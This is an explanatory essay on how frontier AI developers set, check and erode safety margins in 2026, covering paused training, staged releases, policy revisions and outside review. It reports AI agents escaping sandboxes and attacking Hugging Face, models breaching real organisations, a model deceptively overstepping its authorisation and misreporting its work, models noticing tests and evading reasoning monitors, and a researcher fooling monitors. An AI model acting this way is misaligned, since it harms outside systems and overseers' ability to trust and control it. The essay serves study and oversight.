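After a security incident in July, OpenAI stopped certain work in its research clusters, then examined each workload separately to decide whether it could safely resume. This is better than a single restart date, since a harmless job doesn't have to wait for a dangerous one. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. On 18 August, OpenAI said it first wanted to check how models behaved in smaller runs, validate its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. It restarted the run on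 28 August and said that new safety and security requirements were in place.

OpenAI published beforehand what the assessment would cover, but not what result would be sufficient. Outsiders could see that ten days had passed, but had to trust OpenAI about the rest.

On 20 September, 23 days after the restart, OpenAI found that a research model had used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused again, and this time it tried to prove its own defences inadequate by having teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services, escaped from sandboxes and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed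 on 1 October.

OpenAI also removed internet access from training altogether. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*, the models now practise on stored copies of web pages. OpenAI said that, given the present state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security, "the responsible approach is to conduct frontier model training with no internet access". This adds more margin than a better monitor does, because it limits what a model can reach even when nobody has noticed it misbehaving.

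A good milestone calls for positive evidence such as an attempt to break the safeguards, and this attempt provided much stronger evidence than the July replay. OpenAI still worded its conclusion carefully, saying it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from the monitors, so a route that is harder to exploit could still exist.

There was little outside confirmation either. Earlier in the year, a separate review by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two groups it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI's own account, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, appeared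 on 23 October, 22 days after training resumed. If OpenAI had published the conditions before restarting, outsiders could have commented in time to affect the decision.

### Four release decisions in 2026

Developers restricted or cancelled several major releases in 2026. The table separates what each company had published in advance from what it announced with the decision.

| Model | Published beforehand | Announced with the decision |
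|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | regular risk reports, but no general commitment to pause | no general release, because of its skill at finding software flaws |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, both in development and before release | the order of users, with the strongest cyber functions for a few testers first |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (28 September) | a demand for stronger evidence of alignment, with no pass mark | no release, because the model fell short on staying within its authorisation and reporting its work |
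| Gemini 4 Argon (30 September) | critical capability levels and alert thresholds | restricted initial access |

Veja's *O que levou a OpenAI a abandonar lançamento de novo sistema*, a Brazilian magazine report that draws on the news agency AFP, states that Anthropic called off the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April and launched a derived version under tighter restrictions in June. Earlier that year, Anthropic had dropped its general commitment to pause, so the cautious decision in April seems to have been a fresh judgement rather than the result of a rule. But a company that can hold a model back at its own discretion is also free to release the next one, and outsiders have no condition against which to check either choice.

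The plan for GPT-6 Astra was more explicit. OpenAI had assessed the model as "Critical" in cybersecurity and split the release in two. Access for advanced cyber work went first to a small group of "alpha testers", then to members of Daybreak Blue, a tier of OpenAI's programme for trusted defenders. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, the ordinary version is limited to defensive tasks such as secure code review and is blocked for now from creating attack code.

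OpenAI had good reason to separate the two. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests in a set of deliberate attempts to get around its training, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got past the refusals, so the filters and account checks had to stop those. OpenAI also had the model refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considered risky, and monitored all use of the model with tools.

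The plan was weak on the conditions for moving from one stage to the next. *Path to Astra* gives the order in which groups would receive the cyber functions, but no test result, length of time or number of incidents that would open the next stage. The ordinary version moved between stages on a schedule. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations would get it first, with paying ChatGPT customers and developers following "in the coming days". OpenAI announced this at the launch, before the first organisations could have produced any results. A few days is long enough to find a crashing server or a badly set filter but too short to find somebody preparing a serious attack, so the first stage added little margin against misuse.

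OpenAI cancelled the next release altogether. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on earlier models in some respects, but it failed to meet the company's standard for staying within its scope and authorisation and for how it reported its work to users. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, described the problem more harshly, as deception. OpenAI's willingness to give up a finished flagship is some evidence that its internal standard constrained its decisions. The Preparedness Framework deals mainly with what models can do, whereas GPT-6.1 failed on how it behaved, and OpenAI had published no threshold for that.

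The missing pass mark became a problem seven weeks later, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. According to the system card, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. One of the two reasons for cancelling GPT-6.1 was similar. The new model may still have been much better than the cancelled one, since the card compares it with GPT-6, not GPT-6.1. But without a published standard, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether GPT-6.2 met the standard that GPT-6.1 failed or whether OpenAI changed the standard.

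According to the card, GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Both findings make a stage with no recorded incidents weaker evidence of safety than it was in September. OpenAI should therefore want longer stages and more planted tests for each new model, even if the incident count stays at zero.

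Google restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon when it announced the model. Starting small is sensible, but the plan is incomplete until the company also commits to a condition for widening access.

### Open weights cannot be recalled

Measure 4.2 of the Code lists withdrawing or recalling a model among the ways to deal with an unacceptable risk. A company can't do this with published weights, because other people keep their copies, so publication is the only stage with no condition for returning to an earlier one.

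Being able to withdraw a model is worth a great deal when the developer is unsure whether it is safe. Suppose a model turns out to cause EUR 1 million of harm a month. If the company can detect this and withdraw the model within two months, the loss is EUR 2 million. If the weights are public and the copies stay dangerous for five years, the loss is EUR 60 million. For the expected losses to be equal, the chance of such a mistake would have to be 30 times lower with the public release.

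A year without serious misuse at earlier stages, when the model ran only on the company's servers, is little evidence that releasing the weights is safe. The company's filters, account checks and monitors were running during those stages, and none of them protects a downloaded copy. A worst-case test like the one Wallace and colleagues ran on gpt-oss is more relevant.

Under the Code, a company has to protect a model's weights only until it publishes or securely deletes them, because after that there is nothing left to steal.

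A cautious plan would release open weights last, after a waiting period. For example, the developer might publish them only after a year of hosted use, and only if a strengthened version of the model stayed well below the capability threshold, even allowing for several years of improvement in methods. The developer could ask outsiders to repeat the strengthening. Waiting also gives defenders time to fix many of the flaws the model could find.

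### What staging costs

While a model is restricted, most people go without its benefits, which in cybersecurity include protection. A hospital that can't use the best model may leave open a flaw that the model would have found. In an April 2026 action plan, OpenAI argued that frontier cyber capability was unlikely to stay with a few leading American laboratories for long, because techniques spread and competitors adapt. If so, a restricted stage can give defenders a head start, but only if enough of them get access during it.

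This changes the trade-off described for safeguards, because delay allows attacks that defenders would have prevented, as well as reducing revenue and convenience. A developer could reasonably conclude that a six-month stage with 300 testers is less safe than a two-month stage with 3,000 well-chosen ones.

Access is also unequal. Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would get Astra's most advanced cyber functions. Large companies with existing contracts are easier to vet than a town's water company or a volunteer who maintains widely used software, although the volunteer's code may protect more people. The developer can reduce this unfairness by publishing its entry criteria, reserving places for people who maintain important systems, and paying for their use of the model. Some unfairness will remain, because any group small enough to monitor closely leaves most people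 out.

The safeguards add expense and delay. OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring took about 20% as much computation as the model use it monitored. It also warned that Astra's checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious link to security. When misuse is rare, false alarms can far outnumber real cases. If one session in 10,000 is harmful and a monitor wrongly flags 1% of the rest, there will be about 100 false alarms for every harmful session. Staff who spend the day clearing false alarms will be tempted to loosen the monitor, so the plan should specify who may do that and on what evidence.

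All of this adds to the pressure to advance. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that the staggered rollout frustrated users, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and promised broader access soon. OpenAI also regarded sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, so it badly wanted the customers it was holding back. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that when OpenAI launched GPT-6.2, it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and its rival Anthropic was days away from selling shares to the public. These pressures explain why a developer should set its milestones before the launch, when nobody is yet waiting for access, though they don't prove that OpenAI moved too early.

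In 2025, when OpenAI was defending its gradual release of models, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute warned that relying on this approach may expose the world to harmful abilities before anyone has fully mitigated them. Part of OpenAI's reply is that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, and its experience with the long-running model supports this. But the people who run into the first failures outside the company may not have agreed to be part of an experiment. A developer can answer Chaudhry only if it has already done the testing that was possible and has kept each stage small enough that it could accept the worst plausible result.

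## Checking a margin and seeing when it has worn away

Regulators, auditors and large customers often have to judge a safety margin that somebody else set. They can rarely repeat the tests, and they may get only a few weeks to examine work that took the developer months. Because a qualitative margin can't be recalculated the way a bridge's safety factor can, reviewers have to examine the developer's reasons and how it arrived at them. They also need to review the margin more than once, because it can shrink without anyone deciding to reduce it.

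### Five questions for a reviewer

The questions in the table work best in this order because a reviewer who doesn't know what a margin is for can't tell whether the right people set it. The answers come from two imaginary developers, each defending the water-company argument. In that example, untrained people using the model solved 25% of the hacking tasks, and the developer's limit was 60%.

| Question | Weak answer | Strong answer |
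|---|---|---|
| What uncertainty does the margin cover? | "We were conservative throughout." | "24 points for new methods over six months and 9 for sampling error. Nothing for a mistake in the 60% limit." |
| Who judged it? | "Our safety team." | "Five experts, two from outside, who answered privately before they met. One dissented, and we attach her reasons." |
| What would have changed their minds? | "Evidence of serious risk." | "An untrained person breaking into our copy of the network, or a second test team adding more than 5 points." |
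| What was fixed beforehand? | "We follow a rigorous process." | "The 60% limit and the rule for combining the experts' answers. Here is the dated document." |
| Has the margin ever stopped anything? | "No model has come close." | "It delayed our spring launch by five weeks. Here is the record of the decision." |

The strong answer about uncertainty is useful partly because the reviewer learns from it that the 60% limit has no allowance of its own, and can use the available time to examine that gap. With the weak answer, the reviewer would first have to work out what the developer had been conservative about.

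A reviewer needs to know who judged the margin, what each person saw, and who could overrule them. If five experts all read the same summary, written by the team that wants to launch, their judgements are closer to one independent opinion than to five.

The question about changing minds shows whether the margin depends on evidence. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, cites British government guidance that thresholds should rest on "specific, testable observations", so that several observers with the same information would agree whether a model had met them. A reviewer can test this with little effort by giving the developer's condition and test results to two colleagues separately and asking each whether the model met the condition. If they disagree, the developer could also have read the condition either way.

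A condition can pass that check and still be a poor measure of danger. In 2025 xAI's threshold for loss of control was a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a test of whether models lie. Any two observers could agree on whether a model met it. But the Future of Life Institute found that xAI had not tied the number to any threat scenario or particular safeguard, so a reviewer couldn't tell why 49% would be acceptable.

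The reviewer should ask for dated documents to learn what was decided beforehand, because people who know the result tend to remember having expected it.

A margin that has never stopped anything may still be wide enough, because the developer may be new or its models may be far from the threshold. But if several successive models have come closer to the threshold and no decision has changed, the margin probably isn't affecting decisions. A cancelled flagship such as GPT-6.1 Astra counts as a stop, and so do smaller changes, such as an extra round of testing or a feature held back.

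### How margins shrink

Suppose three successive models score 92%, 96% and 97% on a biology test. The scores barely differ, but the newest model could be far more useful to an attacker than the oldest, because the test's questions are now too easy to show the difference. The developer's margin then rests on opinion, even though its reports still contain a page of test results. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the 186-page document, this has happened to Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research, and the company now states its view of that risk with noticeably less confidence. For each test, a reviewer should ask when it last showed a clear difference between two models. If nobody can remember, the developer should stop citing the test as evidence that a margin remains.

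A developer may also count the same margin twice. Suppose the limit is 60% and the model scores 42%, which leaves 18 points. The testing team thinks better elicitation could add 12 points, and the launch team thinks new methods could add 10 points over the next six months. Each team is satisfied because its figure is below 18, but together the two gains would take the model to 64%, above the limit. Neither team's report contains a mistake, but a reviewer can catch the problem by adding up all the allowances.

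Separate judgements sometimes rest on the same assumption. Suppose a filter, an account check and a monitor each miss 10% of serious misuse. If they fail independently, all three miss the same case once in 1,000 times. Now suppose there is also a 5% chance that a shared flaw disables all of them, such as reliance on the same faulty classifier. The chance that all three fail rises to about 5.1%, roughly 50 times as high, and adding a fourth safeguard with the same flaw would hardly help.

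In 2026, a METR researcher spent weeks at Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour (METR, 2026). The researcher played the part of a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR still judged that current models would find this very hard, because the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes and brainstorming. That judgement assumes that models do their planning where a monitor can read it. If a later model can plan without writing much down, every judgement that relies on those monitors weakens at the same time.

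Safeguards can also have gaps that nobody notices. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed that its misuse classifiers had had a gap for eleven months. According to rud.is, the result was a quiet retroactive downgrade of the company's assessment for known types of chemical and biological weapons. During those months the real margin was thinner than the stated one, although neither the model nor the threshold had changed.

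A margin can also shrink because competitors accept more risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a scoring exercise by the non-profit SaferAI, found that several companies measured risk relative to other developers. Meta's threshold, for example, applied only to a model that would "uniquely enable" an attack. This approach has some justification, since holding back a model adds little safety if an equally dangerous one is already on sale. But if each company in turn allows itself 10% more risk than the riskiest company before it, the accepted risk after ten turns is about 2.6 times what it was at the start, even though every company has followed the rule.

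Shrinkage is hardest to notice when it comes from past success. The standard study is *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), in which the sociologist Diane Vaughan examined how NASA came to launch the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board, because hot gas got past the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of its booster rockets. Hot gas had damaged O-rings on earlier flights, though the design allowed for no such damage. Each time, the shuttle came home safely, and engineers studied the damage and judged it acceptable. Eventually they came to expect it. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance" and found that people had mostly followed the rules while it happened.

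Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, found that officials had treated the damage as evidence of safety. On one flight the gas had eroded a ring by a third of its radius. Tests suggested that a ring would fail only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings were not supposed to erode, so the erosion was a sign that something was wrong and could not be used to infer safety.

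The flight record was weaker evidence than it looked. All 24 earlier shuttle missions had returned, but a vehicle that fails on 12% of flights would still have about a 5% chance of completing 24 in a row.

The AI equivalent is a model that gets around a restriction and does nothing harmful. If the developer files the event as low severity and carries on, the next such event will seem ordinary. A reviewer should therefore count surprises as well as harms, and ask which of the developer's beliefs each surprise showed to be false.

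### The July 2026 incidents

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each found that models they were testing had reached other organisations' real systems. Both companies had assumed their tests were isolated.

OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation with about 1,200 agents that it believed were cut off from the outside world. Between 11 and 13 July, about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. Their main aim seemed to be to learn how the evaluation scored them.

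On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

Good testing practice made the assumption of isolation more important. To match a capable attacker, testers remove a model's refusals, give it hacking tools and let it try many times, which is dangerous unless the test environment is isolated. The results were also valid only if the isolation held, because a model that can reach the outside may find information that the testers meant to withhold. When the isolation failed, the developers lost a safeguard and could no longer rely on some of their results.

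If each evaluation has a 1% chance of a configuration error that lets the model out, a company that runs 100 of them has about a 63% chance of at least one escape. A developer could allow for this by adding an independent second barrier, such as an alarm on any outgoing traffic and an automatic shutdown. OpenAI identified its agents a week after the attack ended and four days after the victim had made it public, which suggests that detection was weak.

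OpenAI paused part of its training. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). Such pauses prevent further accidents, but they also interrupt the testing that shows how capable the models are. Pausing doesn't by itself strengthen the isolation, and OpenAI removed live internet access from frontier training only after the second failure, in September.

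### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Anthropic had described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Most readers took this as a promise to pause if necessary. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed that commitment.

The main reason was competition. Anthropic argued that if one developer pauses while others go ahead with weaker protections, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. In the accompanying announcement, Anthropic added that test results had been too ambiguous to persuade other companies or governments to act, that governments had moved slowly, and that some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for a single company. It cited RAND, which considers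 the highest of its security levels for model weights "currently not possible".

Part of the old promise survives. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to delay development and deployment as needed in two situations, both of which concern a "highly capable" model:

- Anthropic has such a model or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to catch up. It must then have a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, and the commitment lasts only as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
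- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument. It must then at least match their precautions.

Neither applies to an ordinary race, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in that situation, but it hasn't promised to. If it goes ahead mainly because its rivals' models are as risky as its own, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board, must both approve the Risk Report.

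Critics disagreed about how much was lost. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any laboratory's safety promises worthless. Williams and Freund also viewed the change negatively at first, but they came to prefer an openly limited commitment to one that the company would not keep. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they point out that a footnote in the old policy already let it lower its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones. They still fault Anthropic for letting people believe the promise was firmer than it was, and they worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitment without the new reports.

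The February rewrite also replaced the entry-level researcher threshold with a single, higher threshold for automated research. Fourteen days earlier, Anthropic had said it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had crossed the old threshold. Crossing it would have required a written case about misaligned goals. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic no longer commits to producing one, although its Risk Reports may contain some of the same analysis.

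In July, Anthropic changed the higher threshold as well. It now considers a model to have crossed that threshold in either of two cases. In the first, Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. In the second, AI capabilities as a whole are improving, or are about to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much to the research. The second case also requires that automation plausibly caused much of the increase and that the trend seems likely to lead to still faster progress.

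The revision settled a case in which AI tools double the pace of progress but only offset a slowdown elsewhere. Suppose effective compute normally grows nine-fold each year. Other sources of progress then weaken, so that growth would be only three-fold a year without AI tools, but the tools bring it back to nine-fold. The tools have doubled the pace relative to progress without them, because three-fold growth would take two years to reach nine-fold, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because progress might continue at its old rate and the threshold is meant to detect AI progress speeding itself up.

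That is a reasonable account of one danger, but it doesn't cover the danger that a model could sabotage research. In the example, AI is responsible for half of the year's progress, and people may understand less and less of their company's research. A model's opportunities to sabotage that research depend on how much of the work it does, whether or not overall progress speeds up. Anthropic has a separate risk category for misaligned models in high-stakes settings, but its plan for that category commits it mainly to describing the risk in its reports.

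Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" only if it crosses the threshold for automated research, so the July wording of that threshold also determines when the two remaining promises to delay can apply and when the company must get an outside review.

### Telling a correction from a retreat

A developer that never revised its thresholds would be stuck with its early mistakes, so revision by itself is no sign of bad faith. A reviewer can examine a change with three questions:

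1. Does the stated reason concern the danger, or the burden on the company?
2. If the old and new texts are both applied to the newest model, does the new one permit something that the old one would have forbidden, or remove a duty?
3. If so, has the developer put something equally binding in its place?

A change to a margin is a correction if the reason for it concerns the danger and the developer has either kept its duties or shown that any it dropped protected nobody. It is a retreat if the developer is freer and nothing equally binding has replaced the duties it dropped. A retreat can still be justified, but the developer should then defend it as a retreat, and outsiders should adjust how much they rely on the margin.

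| Change by Anthropic | Reason given | Effect | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the pause pledge (February) | mainly competition | may continue where it had promised to stop | retreat, openly explained |
| Entry-level researcher threshold removed (February) | part of the general rewrite | no required written case at that level | retreat, partly offset by Risk Reports |
| Novel weapons threshold reworded (May) | closer match to the threat | stricter in one respect, looser in another | unclear until somebody applies both texts |
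| Automated research threshold reworded (July) | closer match to the threat | some duties may start later | correction for runaway progress, with a gap for loss of oversight |

The May change shows why the reviewer has to compare the texts and not just read the explanation. In February, the threshold covered models that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. The current text is stricter about harm, since it covers harm comparable to COVID-19, but it requires more of the model, which must be able to stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists. A model that helped a great deal without replacing a specialist might have crossed only the old threshold, while one that replaced a specialist for a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19 would cross only the new one.

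Anthropic at least publishes a record of its changes and its reasons for them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that some other companies had revised their frameworks without clear justification. One version of Google DeepMind's framework defined a threshold for AI research as substantial acceleration, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. The next version referred only to acceleration from "historical rates". xAI changed many instances of "would" to "may" and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards.

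xAI also published a draft framework with specific capability thresholds. Its Grok 4 model, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. In August, xAI published the final framework without them. There may have been a good reason, but xAI's order of events is the one that should worry a reviewer most: the model passes the line, and then the line disappears.

### Scoring the written policies

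SaferAI's scoring, first published in December 2025, is still one of the most detailed comparisons of the companies' policies. It rates twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. Scores run from 0% to 100%, where 0% means that the policy doesn't mention the matter and 50% means a structured approach with important gaps. Two researchers did the first scoring, and two more checked it for consistency. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so readers can dispute any of them.

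Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so much of the shortfall seems to come from companies not adopting what their competitors already do.

The results on risk tolerance matter most for a safety margin. Risk tolerance is the most risk a company is willing to accept, and the company measures its margin from that point. If the company hasn't said where the point is, a reviewer can't tell whether a model is far enough from it. Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and almost all the others scored below 10%. No company gave its tolerance as a probability of a stated amount of harm. OpenAI, for example, counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars, but did not say how likely such harm would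 have to be before it stopped. No company documented how it had set its tolerance.

These scores measure what companies have written down. A company could score well for thresholds that are far too high, or for promises it then breaks. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. Companies get no credit for careful practices they keep private. SaferAI discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. Anthropic's 34% is for its May 2025 policy, which predates the changes described above, so it doesn't apply to the current version.

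### What outside reviewers can see and compel

A reviewer who reads only published policies can't find a gap in a classifier or a badly isolated test, and reviewers who can see more usually have less power to make the company act.

| Reviewer | What they can see | What they can compel |
|---|---|---|
| SaferAI and other scorers | published policies | nothing |
| METR, reviewing Anthropic's reports | unredacted reports and some other private material | nothing, but it can publish its disagreement |
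| Embedded evaluators, promised in September 2026 | internal systems, on terms agreed with the company | nothing by law |
| The EU's AI Office, since August 2026 | documents and, where necessary, the model itself | answers, changes, withdrawal from the EU market, and fines |
| Auditors under Illinois law, from 2028 | records within the scope of the audit | little directly, though the audit itself is a legal duty |

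METR's reviews show that access can be useful even without legal power. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or any weaker Anthropic model automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which draws on non-public material, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim. The risk may still be very low, but a safety margin depends on the support for that conclusion.

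METR was more favourable about Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by the same model. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the company had generally represented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in some places. Because METR reached different verdicts on two reports from the same company, its favourable review is more believable than one from a reviewer who always approves.

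Anthropic chose to have these reviews. Its policy requires one only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out so much that outsiders couldn't assess the conclusions. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request a review, and it must approve the reviewers. The terms are fairly good. A reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and it can publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information. That freedom to publish is an improvement, as SaferAI had found that none of the twelve companies committed to letting outside evaluators report without interference. But Anthropic asks for the review within 30 days of sharing the report and doesn't promise to wait for it before going ahead.

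Much still depends on what a company reports about itself. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the August report somewhat reassuring because Anthropic disclosed alarming details it didn't have to. He adds that this assumes the company isn't leaving out the worst, which is what an outside reviewer is there to check.

One way to check a margin is to work inside the company. The researcher who fooled Anthropic's monitors could not have found the weakness by reading the company's policy. In February 2026, METR began a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risk from AI agents that the companies use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies' redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions. Readers of a redacted report need that assurance from someone who has seen the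 full version.

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to embedding third-party evaluators in the company. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Before relying on these evaluators, outsiders should ask who chooses and pays them, whether they can see a failed test on the day it fails, and whether they can publish without the company's consent. Outsiders should also ask whether the company can remove evaluators at will, because evaluators who can be removed that way may hesitate to report bad news.

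The EU's AI Office has legal powers as well as access. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models through the Office. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model, require a company to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or withdraw the model in the EU. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of EUR 20 billion, the maximum is EUR 600 million. By comparison, California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own published framework. SaferAI notes that the law is unclear about what counts as a violation.

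The Code of Practice doesn't set a required size for a margin, and larger fines don't determine what the size should be. The AI Office would therefore have to show that a company's reasons were inadequate, which is harder than showing that it fell short of a required number. The five questions would help, because a company that can't name its experts or produce a dated threshold has failed to justify its margin, whatever the right size is.

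Illinois will require outside audits from 2028, and their scope will matter more than their frequency. Anthropic already commissions a third-party review about once a year, but it covers only whether the company followed its own procedures, "not substantive outcomes". Such a review could confirm that Anthropic had published every Risk Report on time and still miss the gap that its classifiers had for eleven months. To find the gap, the reviewers would have had to test the classifiers.
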